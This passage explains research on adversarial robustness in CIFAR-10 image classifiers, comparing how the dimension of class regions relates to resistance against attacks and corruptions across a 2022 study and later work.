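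A class's region can also be large without coming close enough to photographs of other classes for a small attack to reach it. The nearest-class classifier described by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues labels every input, so with ten classes at least one must receive a tenth or more of pixel space. A region that large extends in nearly every direction. If the classifier's probabilities rise steeply enough away from the boundary, almost all of the region also passes the 0.9 threshold. Yet on the measured CIFAR-10 distances, this classifier withstands attacks more than three times the usual size. Photographs occupy so little of pixel space that a region's size is a poor guide to how near it comes to them. Robustness therefore doesn't logically require low-dimensional classes, though the two may still occur together in practice, because nobody knows how to learn this classifier from a realistic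 number of images.

### The opposite trend in 2022

Fort and Ganguli, who also co-wrote the 2026 paper, found in a 2022 study with colleagues that the dimension of a class and robustness rise together. They took a flat slice through pixel space, starting at a training image of another class and extending in random directions, and searched only within the slice for an input that the network put in the target class. They found how many directions the search typically needed to reach a 50% probability for that class, and subtracted this number from 3,072 to get the dimension of the class. For a standard ResNet on CIFAR-10, every class had a dimension above 3,000, so an attacker who could change the image by any amount needed fewer than 72 random directions.

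They then compared WideResNets of 11 widths, each trained from 15 random starts. Networks with higher-dimensional classes lost less accuracy under Gaussian noise and on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C. More training data raised the dimension of the classes, and training on random labels lowered it.

The two results don't necessarily contradict each other. The 2022 networks were trained on varied, artificially altered images but without adversarial training, and they were tested on random noise and corruptions instead of attacks. The slice method also measures how large a class looks from the starting image, which depends on the class's distance from that image as well as its shape. Still, more robust networks can't have lower-dimensional classes as a general rule if the relationship reverses depending on the kind of robustness and how dimension is measured.

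Salvatore and colleagues suggest that new training methods could reduce the dimension directly, which would be a better test than comparing finished networks. One way would be to train a standard network to give low confidence on noise and on images found by searches that start from noise, without showing it any altered photographs. This should lower its participation ratio. If AutoAttack still fooled it on nearly every photograph, a low dimension would not be enough for robustness.
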